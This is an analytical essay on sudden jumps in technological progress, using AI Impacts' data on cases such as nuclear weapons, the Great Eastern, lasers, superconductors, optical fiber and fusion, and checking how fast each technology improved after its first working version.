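| Material | Type of energy | Megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| TNT | Chemical | 4.6 |
| Gasoline | Chemical | 44 |
| Compressed hydrogen | Chemical | 142 |
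| Tritium | Nuclear decay | about 584,000 |
| Uranium | Nuclear fission | about 80,600,000 |

The weakest nuclear store of energy on her list, tritium, holds about 4,000 times as much as the best chemical one, hydrogen, and nothing on the list falls between them.

Because of this gap, a nuclear bomb could waste nearly all of its potential and still be far more powerful than any chemical explosive. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, released about 4,500 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT. Complete fission of the same weight of uranium would release about 17 million times as much energy as TNT, so Fat Man achieved only about one four-thousandth of what was possible, partly because most of its weight was not nuclear material. It was still about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosives.

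The gap alone doesn't explain the jump, since a new technology can at first use very little of its potential. Grace asked why nuclear weapons didn't start out only as powerful as weak chemical bombs and then improve, as jet cars did. Her answer was that they need a critical mass, the smallest amount of material in which a nuclear chain reaction sustains itself. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can split and release two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a smaller piece of material, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. The critical mass depends on the material's shape, its density and what surrounds it. A bomb has to bring together more than this amount very quickly and hold it together long enough for many nuclei to split, so a bomb with too little material can't produce even a weak nuclear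 explosion.

In the Atlantic model, the stock of bomb material is like an aircraft's range, and the critical mass is like the width of the ocean. Half the necessary plutonium is not enough to make even a weaker bomb.

A commenter on Grace's post objected that weak nuclear bombs are possible. A bomb made with plutonium from an ordinary power reactor may blow itself apart too early, or "fizzle," and release the energy of less than a thousand tons of TNT. The United States also deliberately built the Davy Crockett, which had a yield of about 10 tons. These examples show that Grace went too far in ruling out weak nuclear weapons, but they don't weaken her explanation much. The Davy Crockett weighed only tens of kilograms, so it was still hundreds of times as powerful as TNT for its weight. Fat Man would have had to fizzle down to about five tons of TNT, roughly its own weight, to be no better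 than a chemical explosive. It matters more whether a weak bomb would have been easier to build in 1945, and the commenter suggested that it might not have been, since uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce and a full-strength bomb was not much harder to make.

This also helps explain why the first device was already close to a usable weapon. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the bomb, tested its first device in July 1945, and the United States used two bombs in war the following month. There was no useful half-sized version to build first. Korzekwa also noted that because material was scarce, the project had already been pushed to solve practical problems before testing anything.

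### What the Manhattan Project's money bought

The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, spread over several years. The total was roughly 1% of American economic output in 1943. About 90% went to building factories and producing bomb material. Grace argued that the size of the jump in power from nuclear weapons did not depend on how much was spent. If a country had spent a tiny amount on nuclear weapons every year for centuries, it would still have had none for a long time and then, suddenly, powerful ones.

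On this account, physics determined the size of the jump and spending determined its timing. Physicists mostly did not consider nuclear weapons plausible until around 1939, just before the largest war in history. The Manhattan Project funded several methods of enriching uranium at the same time, which makes sense for a government willing to spend more to finish sooner. Grace called her explanation speculative and accepted that it was probably a coincidence that the discovery came so close to the war.

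After the initial jump, nuclear weapons also improved much faster than earlier explosives had. The American B41, a hydrogen bomb that entered service around 1960, weighed about as much as Fat Man but could release the energy of about 25 million tons of TNT, more than a thousand times Fat Man's yield. Explosive yield per unit of weight had therefore doubled about ten times in 15 years, whereas before 1945 it had taken about a thousand years to double twice.

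The cost of explosive power did not show a clear jump. In AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, the researchers estimate the following costs for the same explosive energy as a ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bomb, 1946, production cost only | $16,800 |
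| Early nuclear bomb, 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| American plan of 2013 for 3,000 weapons | $400 |

The evidence is thin. The production cost of an early bomb comes from a remark that the pilot of the Nagasaki mission reportedly made to an admiral just before takeoff. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate leave out the rest of a conventional bomb. The comparison also ignores delivery, even though 20,000 tons of TNT would have filled thousands of bombers and Fat Man needed only one. Still, this evidence doesn't suggest that explosive energy suddenly became much cheaper in 1945.

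Sudden jumps may be more likely on measures that people care less about, because those measures get less effort. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that working hard on a measure uncovers many small improvements, which keeps progress smooth. This could explain why nuclear weapons exceeded the trend in power per unit of weight but not in cost-effectiveness, since buyers of explosives care more about cost. Another explanation, from Grace, is that the new physics made savings possible, but the United States kept paying to get the bomb sooner until it was only about as cost-effective as older weapons.

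New physics does not usually produce a jump in a practical metric. Nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors both followed surprising scientific discoveries, but Grace counted roughly 70 discoveries of similar importance in the 20th century, and only a few appear in her collection of jumps. Nuclear weapons combined a new source of energy, a large lead over everything before them and a minimum size that ruled out a gradual start.

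### A ship and a gun that few people needed

Demand can also produce a jump. If builders could exceed the record but have no reason to, the record is a poor guide to what is possible, and one unusual customer can push the technology past the trend.

The *Great Eastern* is partly an example of this. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, wanted it to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refueling. The traffic to fill it never appeared, so its owners put it on the Atlantic route, where it competed poorly with faster ships. Its first American voyage brought in $120,000 instead of the $700,000 the company had expected. Its cargo holds were never full, and after years of losses the company sold it in 1864 to a firm that used it to lay telegraph cable.

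Technology played a part too. The longest wooden warships in the Royal Navy were about 335 feet long, and their hulls strained so badly that the seams opened. The *Great Eastern* was 692 feet long and had a double hull of iron. AI Impacts therefore attributes its size to both innovation and poor financial decisions. But iron hulls were already in use before 1858. Brunel's earlier ship, the *Great Britain* of 1845, had one, and The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists that ship at 3,270 gross tons, a measure of internal volume. The *Great Eastern* measured 18,915 gross tons, while the *City of Paris*, a large liner of 1889, measured only 10,499. Shipbuilders had thirty more years of experience by then and still built much smaller ships, which suggests that demand limited size more than engineering did.

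The Paris Gun is a purer case of unusual demand. Encyclopedia Astronautica's *Paris Gun* describes a weapon 34 meters long that fired a 120-kilogram shell containing only 7 kilograms of explosive. From March to August 1918, three of these guns fired 351 shells at Paris and killed 256 people. Germany wanted to frighten Parisians, which may explain why its engineers accepted poor accuracy and a small payload. Grace suggested that such a gun might have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

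Altitude rose sharply as a by-product of range, because the gun was meant to bombard a city from very far away. If we ignore the air again, a shell fired at 45 degrees rises to a height of a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels, so a gun that hits a city 75 miles away has to send its shells roughly 20 miles up.

The measured jump in altitude is also doubtful. Grace's summary gives the earlier record as about one mile, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) lists a balloon that reached 7,280 meters, or about four and a half miles, in 1803. The researchers calculated the gun's 227-year lead from data they considered especially likely to be incomplete, and they appear to have missed weather balloons. A photograph caption from NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, describes balloons reaching 23,870 meters in July 1913. The gun's shells reached 42,300 meters, which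 is about 117 years ahead of a straight-line trend through the 1803 and 1913 records. An Italian weather balloon reportedly reached 37,000 meters around 1911, which would reduce the lead to about 12 years. The Paris Gun greatly outdid earlier guns, but it probably doesn't belong among the ten large, robust jumps in the collection.

Demand and new engineering can also both contribute to a jump. The George Washington Bridge, which opened in 1931, connects New York City with New Jersey and later became the busiest motor vehicle bridge in the world, so the crossing was unusually valuable. Its designer, Othmar Ammann, also relied on a then-unconfirmed theory that a longer deck needs less stiffness relative to its length because its weight steadies it. The main span was about 350 times as long as the deck was thick, compared with the usual ratio of about 60 for long suspension bridges. Grace was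 not sure how much each factor contributed.

If weak demand leaves room for jumps, steady competition should prevent them. Ocean liner records offer some support for this. Shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner in regular Atlantic service, and from 1841 to 1909 only one of their records was ten or more years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts considered this weak evidence that jumps are more likely in neglected metrics. It is weak because the 1919 Atlantic flight also attracted plenty of attention, with a large cash prize from the *Daily Mail* and several competing teams. That effort could not produce a series of small gains in the Atlantic record, because no airplane could make the crossing until it had enough range.

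### Which jumps could people have forecast?

The ICBM was the easiest to foresee. In June 1944 a German V-2 rocket, fired straight up, reached an altitude of about 175 kilometers. By the formula for projectiles, the same rocket fired at 45 degrees would travel about 350 kilometers. It was already several times as fast as any airplane, and lacked only the range to cross the Atlantic, which was about seven times as far. Anyone who did the calculation would have known that the record speed for crossing the Atlantic would jump when a rocket first did it, and by roughly how much.

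RussianSpaceWeb, a site on the history of Soviet and Russian rocketry, dates the start of the Soviet and American long-range missile programs to 1946, eleven years before the R-7 flew. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Air Force Got the ICBM*, American Air Force leaders of the 1940s recognized the potential of the ICBM but regarded missiles as a supplement to airplanes, not a replacement.

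A forecaster could have made a similar calculation for the Atlantic flight by following aircraft range instead of ship speed. Range had to grow from under a thousand feet in 1903 to about 1,600 miles, which is at least 13 doublings. This took 16 years, so range doubled about every 15 months. A forecaster who overestimated that doubling time by a quarter would have predicted the crossing for 1923, four years late, and a jump of nearly 440 years instead of 351. The forecaster would still have been right that a large jump was coming.

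These calculations are easier in hindsight, because we know which technology reached its threshold and which distance mattered. A forecaster in 1905 would also have had to consider airships and faster liners, with little evidence that aircraft range would keep doubling.

Nuclear weapons came with much less warning. There had been no series of weaker nuclear bombs approaching the power of TNT, so there was no trend to extrapolate. Before the late 1930s, someone who knew how much energy atoms held could have calculated that a nuclear bomb would be extraordinarily powerful if it worked, but not whether it would work. Once physicists understood fission, forecasters could have tracked estimates of the critical mass and the production of fissile material, but wartime secrecy soon hid both from the public.

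Past performance was also a poor guide to the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun, because both depended on a particular customer's decision. But the ship took about four years to build and was hard to hide. Anyone who followed the shipping news could have predicted the new record well before the launch, while the people of Paris had no such notice of the gun.

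## How fast did technologies improve after their first working version?

A correct forecast of the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic would not have shown how fast planes would improve afterward. Korzekwa expected new technologies to improve very quickly at first, but he supported this mostly with one-line examples. There are enough dates and figures to check the claim more closely for the transatlantic telegraph, the laser, penicillin, high-temperature superconductors and optical fiber. All five had a period of fast progress, but some of these periods were short, and penicillin's came more than a decade late. The delay before practical use ranged from 18 months to about 20 years.

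### The transatlantic telegraph

Before 1858, messages crossed the Atlantic by ship, which took about nine days at the record steamship speed of 14 knots. The Atlantic Telegraph Company's cable snapped repeatedly in 1857 and 1858 before the company connected Ireland to Newfoundland on August 5, 1858.

The 1858 Atlantic telegraph cable barely worked. The first official message took about 17 hours, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018). Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to travel west, or about 6 words an hour, and President James Buchanan's 149-word reply took 10 hours to travel east, or about 15 words an hour. The signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. Even so, the operators' logs suggest that messages arrived reasonably accurately when the cable worked at all, according to *Messages Carried by the 1858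 Atlantic Telegraph Cable*.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked for only three weeks according to Korzekwa, while AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* says six. The IET, a British engineering institution, dates its end to October 20, eleven weeks after the ships had finished laying it. These accounts probably disagree because the cable failed gradually. It had manufacturing faults, the laying machinery had damaged it, and the company's electrician, Wildman Whitehouse, damaged it further by applying up to 2,000 volts. Korzekwa notes that the team disagreed about basic properties of signals in very long cables.

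Investors then lost confidence, and the project's main promoter, Cyrus Field, could not raise enough money for another attempt until 1864. The next cable broke in 1865, after the *Great Eastern* had laid more than a thousand miles of it. The 1866 cable lasted, and estimates of its speed range from about eight words a minute to a little over twelve. The lower figure comes from *Start of Transatlantic Cable Service*, a short history by the stamp dealer Mystic Stamp Company. At that speed, the Queen's greeting would have taken about 12 minutes instead of 16 hours. This is 78 times as fast, a doubling time of about 15 months over eight years.

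AI Impacts based its measurements on a 140-character message, which is about 25 words long. Sending one took nine days by ship, about four hours by the first cable in 1858, and about three minutes by the cable of 1866. The first cable cut the time by a factor of roughly 50, and the second by a factor of roughly 80. The second jump still equals fewer years of progress at the past rate (1,335, against 2,085 for the first), because including the first cable in the past trend made that rate much higher.

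On this metric, the telegraph made two large jumps in level, and the 15-month doubling time covers only the period between them. The only later and better cables AI Impacts mentions came about thirty and sixty years after 1866, so the two jumps don't establish a lasting change in the growth rate.

The price kept falling for longer. In August 1866, Scientific American's editors complained in *Cost to Message London Is "Exorbitant"* that a 20-word message had cost them $120 in gold. The American broadcaster PBS reports that the cable carried only about 50 messages a day shortly after it opened, partly because of the cost. If each had 20 words, customers were using less than a tenth of what the cable could carry at eight words a minute. The price per word fell from £1 to about a third of that within three years and to a twelfth by 1884, halving about every five years on average.

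### The laser

Light intensity is the power that light delivers to a given area. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in light intensity* traces its growth from the burning glasses of ancient Greece. The intensity of the brightest known sources grew by only about 0.25% a year for more than two thousand years. By the mid-1930s, the most intense known sources were mercury arc lamps, which pass an electric current through gas. In the 1940s, the Manhattan Project developed the argon flash, in which an explosion sends a shock wave through argon and heats it to about 25,000 kelvin (degrees Celsius above absolute zero). Earlier lamps and explosives had reached 4,000 to 5,000 kelvin.

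Theodore Maiman operated the first laser on May 16, 1960, by shining a flash lamp on a ruby rod with silver-coated surfaces. An ordinary lamp has to get hotter to get brighter, but a laser releases stored energy as highly organized light that people can compress into very short pulses and focus on a tiny area. *Physical Review Letters* rejected Maiman's report because an editor thought it was more of the same work Maiman had just published.

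The highest available light intensity grew extremely fast after 1960, although estimates of the rate differ. According to Korzekwa, it doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, and about every six months for more than 15 years after the first laser. AI Impacts gives a doubling time of four months for the first 15 years. Over 15 years, doubling every six months multiplies intensity by about a billion, while doubling every four months multiplies it by about 35 trillion. Korzekwa collected the data behind both estimates. He had to infer many of the intensities from incomplete records, and no other researcher checked his inferences.

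With either figure, intensity grew more slowly after the first 15 years. AI Impacts estimates that it doubled once a year on average over roughly five decades of lasers, or about 48 times by 2008, when its data end. If intensity doubled every six months at first, 30 of those doublings came in the first 15 years and the other 18 took 33 years, or about 22 months each. If it doubled every four months, 45 came in the first 15 years and the other three took about 11 years each, which is no faster than before the laser.

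AI Impacts also gives the average growth in intensity from 1943 to 2008 as 190% a year, which is almost certainly a mistake. Growth at that rate for 65 years would have multiplied intensity by about 10^30, but the best lasers are only about 10^16 times as intense as an argon flash. Grace's figure of 90% a year fits much better.

AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in light intensity when the laser appeared in 1960. It found one of about 1,000 years for the argon flash, though Grace did not consider that jump robust. But the method made a jump in 1960 hard to detect. Because the argon flash was so far above the ancient trend, the researchers started a new trend with the arc lamp of 1936. The energy that a hot surface gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so going from the arc lamp's 5,000 kelvin to the argon flash's 25,000 is a gain of about 600 times in seven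 years, or a doubling every nine months. If that pace had continued until 1960, the record would have been millions of times as high as the argon flash, so the first laser could have been far more intense than any lamp without being ahead of the trend. The evidence that the growth rate changed is much clearer than the evidence that there was no jump.

Some uses of the laser came quickly. Surgeons successfully treated an eye with a laser within 18 months of Maiman's demonstration, according to Korzekwa, and laser rangefinders followed a few years later. But the first mass-market product based on the laser was the compact disc, which Physics World dates to the 1980s. A disc player needs a cheap, reliable and very weak laser, so record intensity contributed little to that product.

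### Penicillin

Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, when he noticed that a mold had killed bacteria in one of his lab dishes. The drug improved little over the next ten years, which Korzekwa attributes largely to skepticism and disagreement about it. Fleming insisted that it was suitable only for treating surface infections. If his discovery counts as the first demonstration, penicillin is a poor example of rapid early improvement.

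Progress sped up after Howard Florey and Ernst Chain, at Oxford, set out to turn penicillin into an injectable drug. In February 1941 the Oxford team treated a policeman, Albert Alexander, who had a severe infection. He began to recover, but the supply ran out within days, even though the team extracted penicillin from his urine and reused it. He died the following month.

Penicillin had worked, but early cultures produced too little of it, only a few units per milliliter of broth (a unit measures antibacterial strength and equals less than a millionth of a gram of penicillin). American researchers found better strains, including one from a moldy cantaloupe. They fed the mold a by-product of corn milling and grew it in deep tanks instead of shallow containers. By the end of the war, the best strains yielded several hundred units per milliliter.

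American penicillin output rose from about 21 billion units in 1943 to 1.7 trillion in 1944 and 6.8 trillion in 1945. It grew more than 300-fold in two years, doubling about every three months. These figures overstate how fast the technology improved, because much of the increase came from building more factories. Yield per milliliter is a better measure of technique, and it rose roughly a hundredfold over several years.

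Neither figure shows a jump in how well doctors could treat disease. For syphilis, Grace found that American deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. Treatment had already improved a great deal before penicillin, whose predecessor was called the "magic bullet." Not long before that, doctors had usually prescribed mercury, and some had deliberately infected patients with malaria.

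The Allied armies had large supplies of penicillin by 1944, 16 years after Fleming discovered it but only three years after the Oxford team treated its first patient. Whether its development looks slow or fast therefore depends on which event is taken as the starting point.

### High-temperature superconductors

Superconductors work only below a certain temperature, and the metric here is the highest such temperature for any material. Mercury, the first known superconductor, set the record at 4.2 kelvin in 1911. By the early 1980s the record was still below 30 kelvin, which physicists thought was about the theoretical limit. In 1986 researchers discovered superconductivity in a ceramic containing copper and oxygen, and related materials soon raised the record much further. The jumps in the table come from AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*.

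| Year | Material | Record temperature (kelvin) | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 | None (first record) |
| 1941 | Niobium nitride | 16 | 14 |
| 1986 | Lanthanum barium copper oxide | 35 | 26 |
| 1987 | Yttrium barium copper oxide | 93 | 140 |
| 1987 | Bismuth-based copper oxide | 105 | 10 |
| 1988 | Another copper oxide | about 125 | Under 10 |
| 1993 | Mercury-based copper oxide | 133 | Under 10 |

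Grace thought the case looked less like one jump than the start of a new rate of progress, because the first copper oxide was only modestly ahead of the trend. She wondered why the least surprising material had come first. She guessed that many copper oxides are unremarkable, and that people remember an unremarkable one only if it was discovered before the more exciting ones.

AI Impacts reports that the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 kelvin a year from 1911 to 1986 and by 5.7 kelvin a year after that. The earlier rate matches the record's rise of about 31 kelvin over those 75 years. The later rate needs more careful interpretation because it runs to the group's last data point, which appears to be hydrogen sulfide in 2015. That material superconducts at about 203 kelvin, but only under extremely high pressure.

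The record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure rose by about 45 kelvin a year from 1986 to 1988 and by less than 2 kelvin a year from 1988 to 1993. It then did not rise for more than 30 years, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures*. Researchers at Argonne and the University of Houston eventually raised it to 151 kelvin, the figure in Sabine's Newsletter, by squeezing a copper oxide to about 300 times the pressure at the bottom of the ocean and then releasing the pressure so quickly that the altered structure survived. A forecaster who assumed in 1993 that the record would rise by 5.7 kelvin a year from then on would have expected a room-temperature superconductor by the early 2020s.

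The higher records mattered in practice because yttrium barium copper oxide superconducts at 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which is much cheaper than the liquid helium that earlier superconductors needed. But power cables and magnets need long, flexible wire, not just the tiny samples that can set a temperature record. Copper oxides are brittle, and current passes poorly between misaligned crystals. Manufacturers were selling bismuth-based wire by the 1990s, but long lengths of yttrium-based tape only from about the mid-2000s, nearly 20 years after the discovery.

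Superconductors are still niche products. Argonne National Laboratory gives medical scanners and particle accelerators as the main examples, and attributes the limited use to the cost and complexity of cooling. Material quality also remains a problem. Gambino, Di Eugenio and colleagues (2026) explain in *The diffusion-driven orthorhombic to tetragonal transition in YBa2Cu3O7* that defects can weaken or destroy superconductivity in yttrium barium copper oxide. They also describe renewed interest in copper oxides for the next generation of magnets.

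### Optical fiber

Engineers often judge a communication line by multiplying the number of bits it carries each second by the distance the signal can travel before a repeater has to regenerate it. In 1975 the best copper coaxial cable carried 274 million bits a second but needed a repeater about every kilometer.

Glass fibers in the 1960s lost about 90% of the light within a few meters. In 1970 researchers at Corning, an American glassmaker, made a fiber in which about 1% of the light survived a full kilometer. By 1979 a Japanese group had raised the share surviving a kilometer to about 95%. Telephone companies began field trials in 1977, and commercial systems followed in 1980.

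| Year | System | Megabits per second | Distance (km) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Best coaxial cable | 274 | 1 | 274 |
| 1980 | First commercial fiber | 45 | 10 | 450 |
| 1987 | Second-generation commercial fiber | 1,700 | 50 | 85,000 |
| 1999 | Laboratory record | 500,000 | 4,000 | about 2 billion |

The first commercial fiber carried far fewer bits per second than the coaxial cable but needed fewer repeaters. The product of bit rate and distance had been growing by about 11% a year before fiber, which predicts about 460 for 1980, close to the actual figure of 450. Between 1980 and 1987, however, the product for commercial systems doubled about every 11 months. The 1999 record, from Laser Focus World's *Photonic Frontiers*, implies a similar pace, although it is a laboratory result that is not directly comparable with a commercial system, and the experiment used amplifiers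 to carry the signal so far.

Korzekwa says that bits per second times distance doubled every six years before fiber and every two years after it. The six-year figure agrees with growth of 11% a year, but the two-year figure looks too long. The measure grew by a factor of about 10^18 between 1840 and 2015, which is about 60 doublings. At one every six years, about 23 of them happened before 1977. The other 37 took 38 years, or about one year each. A chart caption in Fantone's *Reflecting on 50 Years of Fiber Optics* also describes the growth rate as soaring after fiber deployment began in the late 1970s.

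Whether fiber also caused a jump depends on the curve. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) puts fiber 27 years ahead of an exponential trend but less than ten years ahead of a double exponential:

product = e^(*a* × e^(*bt*))

Here *t* is time, and *a* and *b* are positive constants. On this curve the doubling time keeps shrinking even if nobody invents anything special. The researchers thought this curve fitted better and concluded that there was no jump. They also suspected that their data left out the best coaxial cables and the worst early fibers, so the real difference was at most a factor of two. In 2023 they added a warning that the page contained uncorrected errors, though they expected this conclusion to survive.

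Assuming a double exponential trend removes the jump, but it also weakens the claim that fiber changed the growth rate. If the doubling time was already shrinking, fiber may only have continued an earlier acceleration. Korzekwa acknowledges this in a footnote and says he is unsure how to interpret the case.

The capacity that companies installed grew less steadily. The first fiber cable crossed the Atlantic in 1988, 18 years after Corning's breakthrough. AI Impacts found that total transatlantic capacity grew unusually fast from 1996 to 2001, then stagnated for about 15 years. It suspected that companies had built too much during the dot-com boom. Laboratory records kept rising during those years. In 2012, researchers sent a thousand trillion bits a second through a single fiber with 12 cores.

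### Do jumps usually bring faster growth?

These histories contain several combinations of jumps and growth rates. The doubling times in the table are approximate.

| Technology | Jump in level | Change in growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph (message speed) | 2,085 years, then 1,335 years | Unclear, with few later records |
| Laser (light intensity) | None found in 1960 | Doubling time fell from 10 years to 4–6 months, for about 15 years |
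| Penicillin (American output) | Not measured | Doubling time of 3 months from 1943 to 1945 |
| Superconductors (temperature) | 140 years | From 0.41 to 45 kelvin a year, for two years |
| Optical fiber (bits per second times distance) | None, if growth was double exponential | Doubling time fell from 6 years to 1–2 years |

Across a broader set of 38 trends, Grace found 15 that sharply changed pace, 14 of which did so at least once at the same time as a jump. Twenty of the 38 contained a jump of ten years or more, so if jumps were unrelated to growth rates, about eight of the 15 should have had one. At least 14 did, compared with at most six of the other 23. If the trends were independent, the probability of such a lopsided split arising by chance would be about 1 in 20,000.

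But the trends are not independent, since several describe the same ships or buildings. Grace identified the changes in growth rate at a glance, without a fixed rule, and warned that her numbers might be a bit off. Someone who already knows where the jumps are may be more likely to see a change in growth rate there. A proper check would require defining a sharp change in advance and having someone who had not seen the list of jumps look for such changes.

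The count is also of limited use for forecasting. It shows how many of the trends that changed pace also jumped, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know how often jumps mark the start of faster growth. The collection contains 88 jumps, so unless each of the 14 trends changed pace several times, most jumps, like that of the *Great Eastern*, did not.

Faster growth can also be temporary. The Pyramid of Djoser stood 62.5 meters tall, and within about a century Egyptian builders had reached 146.5 meters. Grace considered this change in growth rate more fundamental than the jump in height that began it. But nobody built anything taller until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311, almost four thousand years later.

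Other changes lasted longer. According to AI Impacts, the number of books produced in Western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years afterward. The group also measured a jump in book production, but Grace thought the faster growth was the clearer effect. Book production measures a whole industry, so its growth depended on more readers and printers as well as better presses.

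### From a record to a useful product

Superconductors had a large jump and improved rapidly for two years, but turning them into long yttrium-based tape then took about two decades. Optical fiber had no clear jump, but companies were selling it ten years after Corning's first low-loss fiber. The telegraph took eight years to become a lasting service, partly because investors had given up on it.

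A better guide to the delay is whether the record measured what was holding the technology back. The record for fiber largely did, since customers wanted more bits over longer distances, and every improvement made the lines cheaper to run. The temperature record for superconductors did not show whether anyone could make a kilometer of wire. The speed of the first telegraph messages was a poor guide to whether the cable would survive until the next month. Florey's team already had a working drug in penicillin, and the relevant metric was how much a factory could produce.

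The delay can also be short even when a process needs heavy industry. In 1909, Fritz Haber demonstrated the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertilizer from nitrogen in the air. By 1913, the German chemical company BASF was using it to produce ammonia on an industrial scale. Korzekwa incorrectly dates the process to 1920.

The error affects Korzekwa's argument because he used the Haber process to show that lesser-known advances usually come before a famous one. He dated two earlier methods of capturing nitrogen to 1910 and 1912, which would put both after Haber's demonstration. Factories were already using the electric arc and cyanamide processes to capture nitrogen by about 1905. If those are the methods he meant, his example still holds, but all its dates should be earlier.

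## When does a first demonstration lead to slow progress or none?

Korzekwa claimed that technologies generally improve quickly after the first version. Ammonia made from air, for example, went from Haber's laboratory to BASF's factory in four years. The hardest tests of the claim are technologies that seem likely to contradict it, such as fuel cells. William Grove built the first ones around 1839, but nobody relied on one for practical power until the 1960s.

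### Controlled fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. In 1934, physicists at Cambridge fused deuterium nuclei by firing a beam of them at a target. In 1958, a team at Los Alamos produced fusion in a hot gas briefly confined by a magnetic field. Both experiments used far more energy than they released.

The usual metric is gain, the energy that fusion releases divided by the energy delivered to heat or compress the fuel. Gain first exceeded 1 on December 5, 2022, at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser in California. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022) reports that 2.05 megajoules of laser light produced about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. The result came 64 years after the Los Alamos experiment and 88 years after the one at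 Cambridge.

The table compares NIF with JET, a European machine that confined its fuel in a doughnut-shaped magnetic field. Most of the figures appear in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), and the 0.72 comes from Physics Magazine (2022).

| Date | Machine | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | JET | 0.67 |
| August 2021 | NIF | 0.72 |
| 2021 | JET | 0.33 |
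| December 2022 | NIF | 1.5 |
| 2023 | JET | 0.37 |
| February 2024 | NIF | about 2.4 |
| April 2025 | NIF | 4.13 |

JET's gain was lower in 2023 than in 1997, even though its 2023 experiment released 69 megajoules, a record for a single fusion experiment. Wurzel and Hsu explain that the later experiments aimed at long pulses rather than high gain. As of 2025, no machine of JET's type had beaten the gain JET reached in 1997.

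If the first demonstration of fusion was the one in 2022, fusion fits Korzekwa's claim well. NIF's gain rose from 1.5 to 4.13 in 28 months, doubling about every 20 months. But someone who applied the claim in 1958 would have waited decades for a machine that released more energy than went into its fuel. NIF alone cost $3.5 billion, opened in 2009 and missed its 2012 target for this milestone. In 2016 the government agency that funds it doubted that the laser would ever succeed.

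NIF is also improving less steadily than its recent records suggest. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs the facility, says that the record experiment of April 2025 repeated a design that had previously released only 5 megajoules. The repeat released 8.6 megajoules from almost the same laser energy, which the laboratory attributes to a better-made target and improved laser delivery. The New Indian Express' *The race to unlock near-limitless fusion energy* reports that an experiment in June 2026 released 7.9 megajoules, so the record still stood after 14 months.

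Damage to the optics has forced the laboratory to lower the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules. Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, expects an upgraded laser to begin operating in 2032, if funding allows, and to release more than 30 megajoules per experiment.

Even that would be far from a power plant. In 2022 NIF drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for each experiment, so the record output of 8.6 megajoules is about 3% of that. A plant would also have to turn heat into electricity, mass-produce the fuel capsules, fire the laser continually and make its own tritium. Progress on magnetic machines is no quicker. ITER, the large international successor to JET, plans to start using deuterium and tritium in 2039.

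### Fuel cells and supersonic airliners

A fuel cell combines a fuel, usually hydrogen, with oxygen and produces electricity without burning anything. Grove dipped platinum strips in dilute acid and surrounded their upper ends with gas. The reaction happened only along the narrow line where gas, acid and platinum met, so each cell gave little current. In 1889 Ludwig Mond and Carl Langer built a better version, but it needed a lot of platinum, and steam-driven generators already supplied cheaper electricity.

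The English engineer Francis Bacon demonstrated a five-kilowatt fuel cell system in 1959, after more than 20 years of work. In August 1965 the American spacecraft Gemini 5 flew with fuel cells, 126 years after Grove's experiments. Fuel cells suited spacecraft because batteries were too heavy for a mission of a week or more, and NASA could pay prices that no power company would have considered. The delay was at least partly because the early cells were poor and because, for more than a century, almost every possible customer had a better source of power.

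Supersonic flight improved much faster at first. Chuck Yeager flew at 1.06 times the speed of sound in October 1947, and research pilots reached twice the speed of sound in 1953 and three times in 1956. For aircraft speed, this is what Korzekwa's claim predicts.

Supersonic passenger flights did not begin until January 1976, when Concorde entered service at about twice the speed of sound. Airlines flew only 14 Concordes, and their last passenger flight was in October 2003. Concorde's Soviet rival, the Tu-144, carried passengers for about seven months. No airline has offered supersonic flights since Concorde retired, so the fastest scheduled Atlantic crossing is now slower than it was in 1976.

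Improving on Concorde would have been expensive. Flying much faster would have overheated its aluminum skin, and a new design would have needed years of testing before it could carry passengers. Supersonic aircraft also produce a loud boom, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, which removed many of the most valuable routes. With so few buyers, the manufacturers never built the improved version they had planned.

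### The pyramids

The Egyptian pyramids also grew taller quickly and then stopped. Grace reports that before them, the tallest structures took about seven thousand years to go from 5 to 13 meters, a doubling time of about 5,000 years. In the century from the Pyramid of Djoser to the Great Pyramid, the doubling time was about 80 years. Progress then paused for almost four thousand years, and nothing exceeded the Great Pyramid by more than 20% until the Eiffel Tower in 1889.

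Pyramids stopped getting taller partly because a pyramid twice as tall with the same shape needs eight times as much stone. The Great Pyramid contained about 2.6 million cubic meters, so one twice as tall would have needed about 21 million. Builders had come close to the practical limit of the design, and a much taller structure needed a different one. The Eiffel Tower is twice as tall as the Great Pyramid, but its iron frame weighs roughly a thousandth as much.

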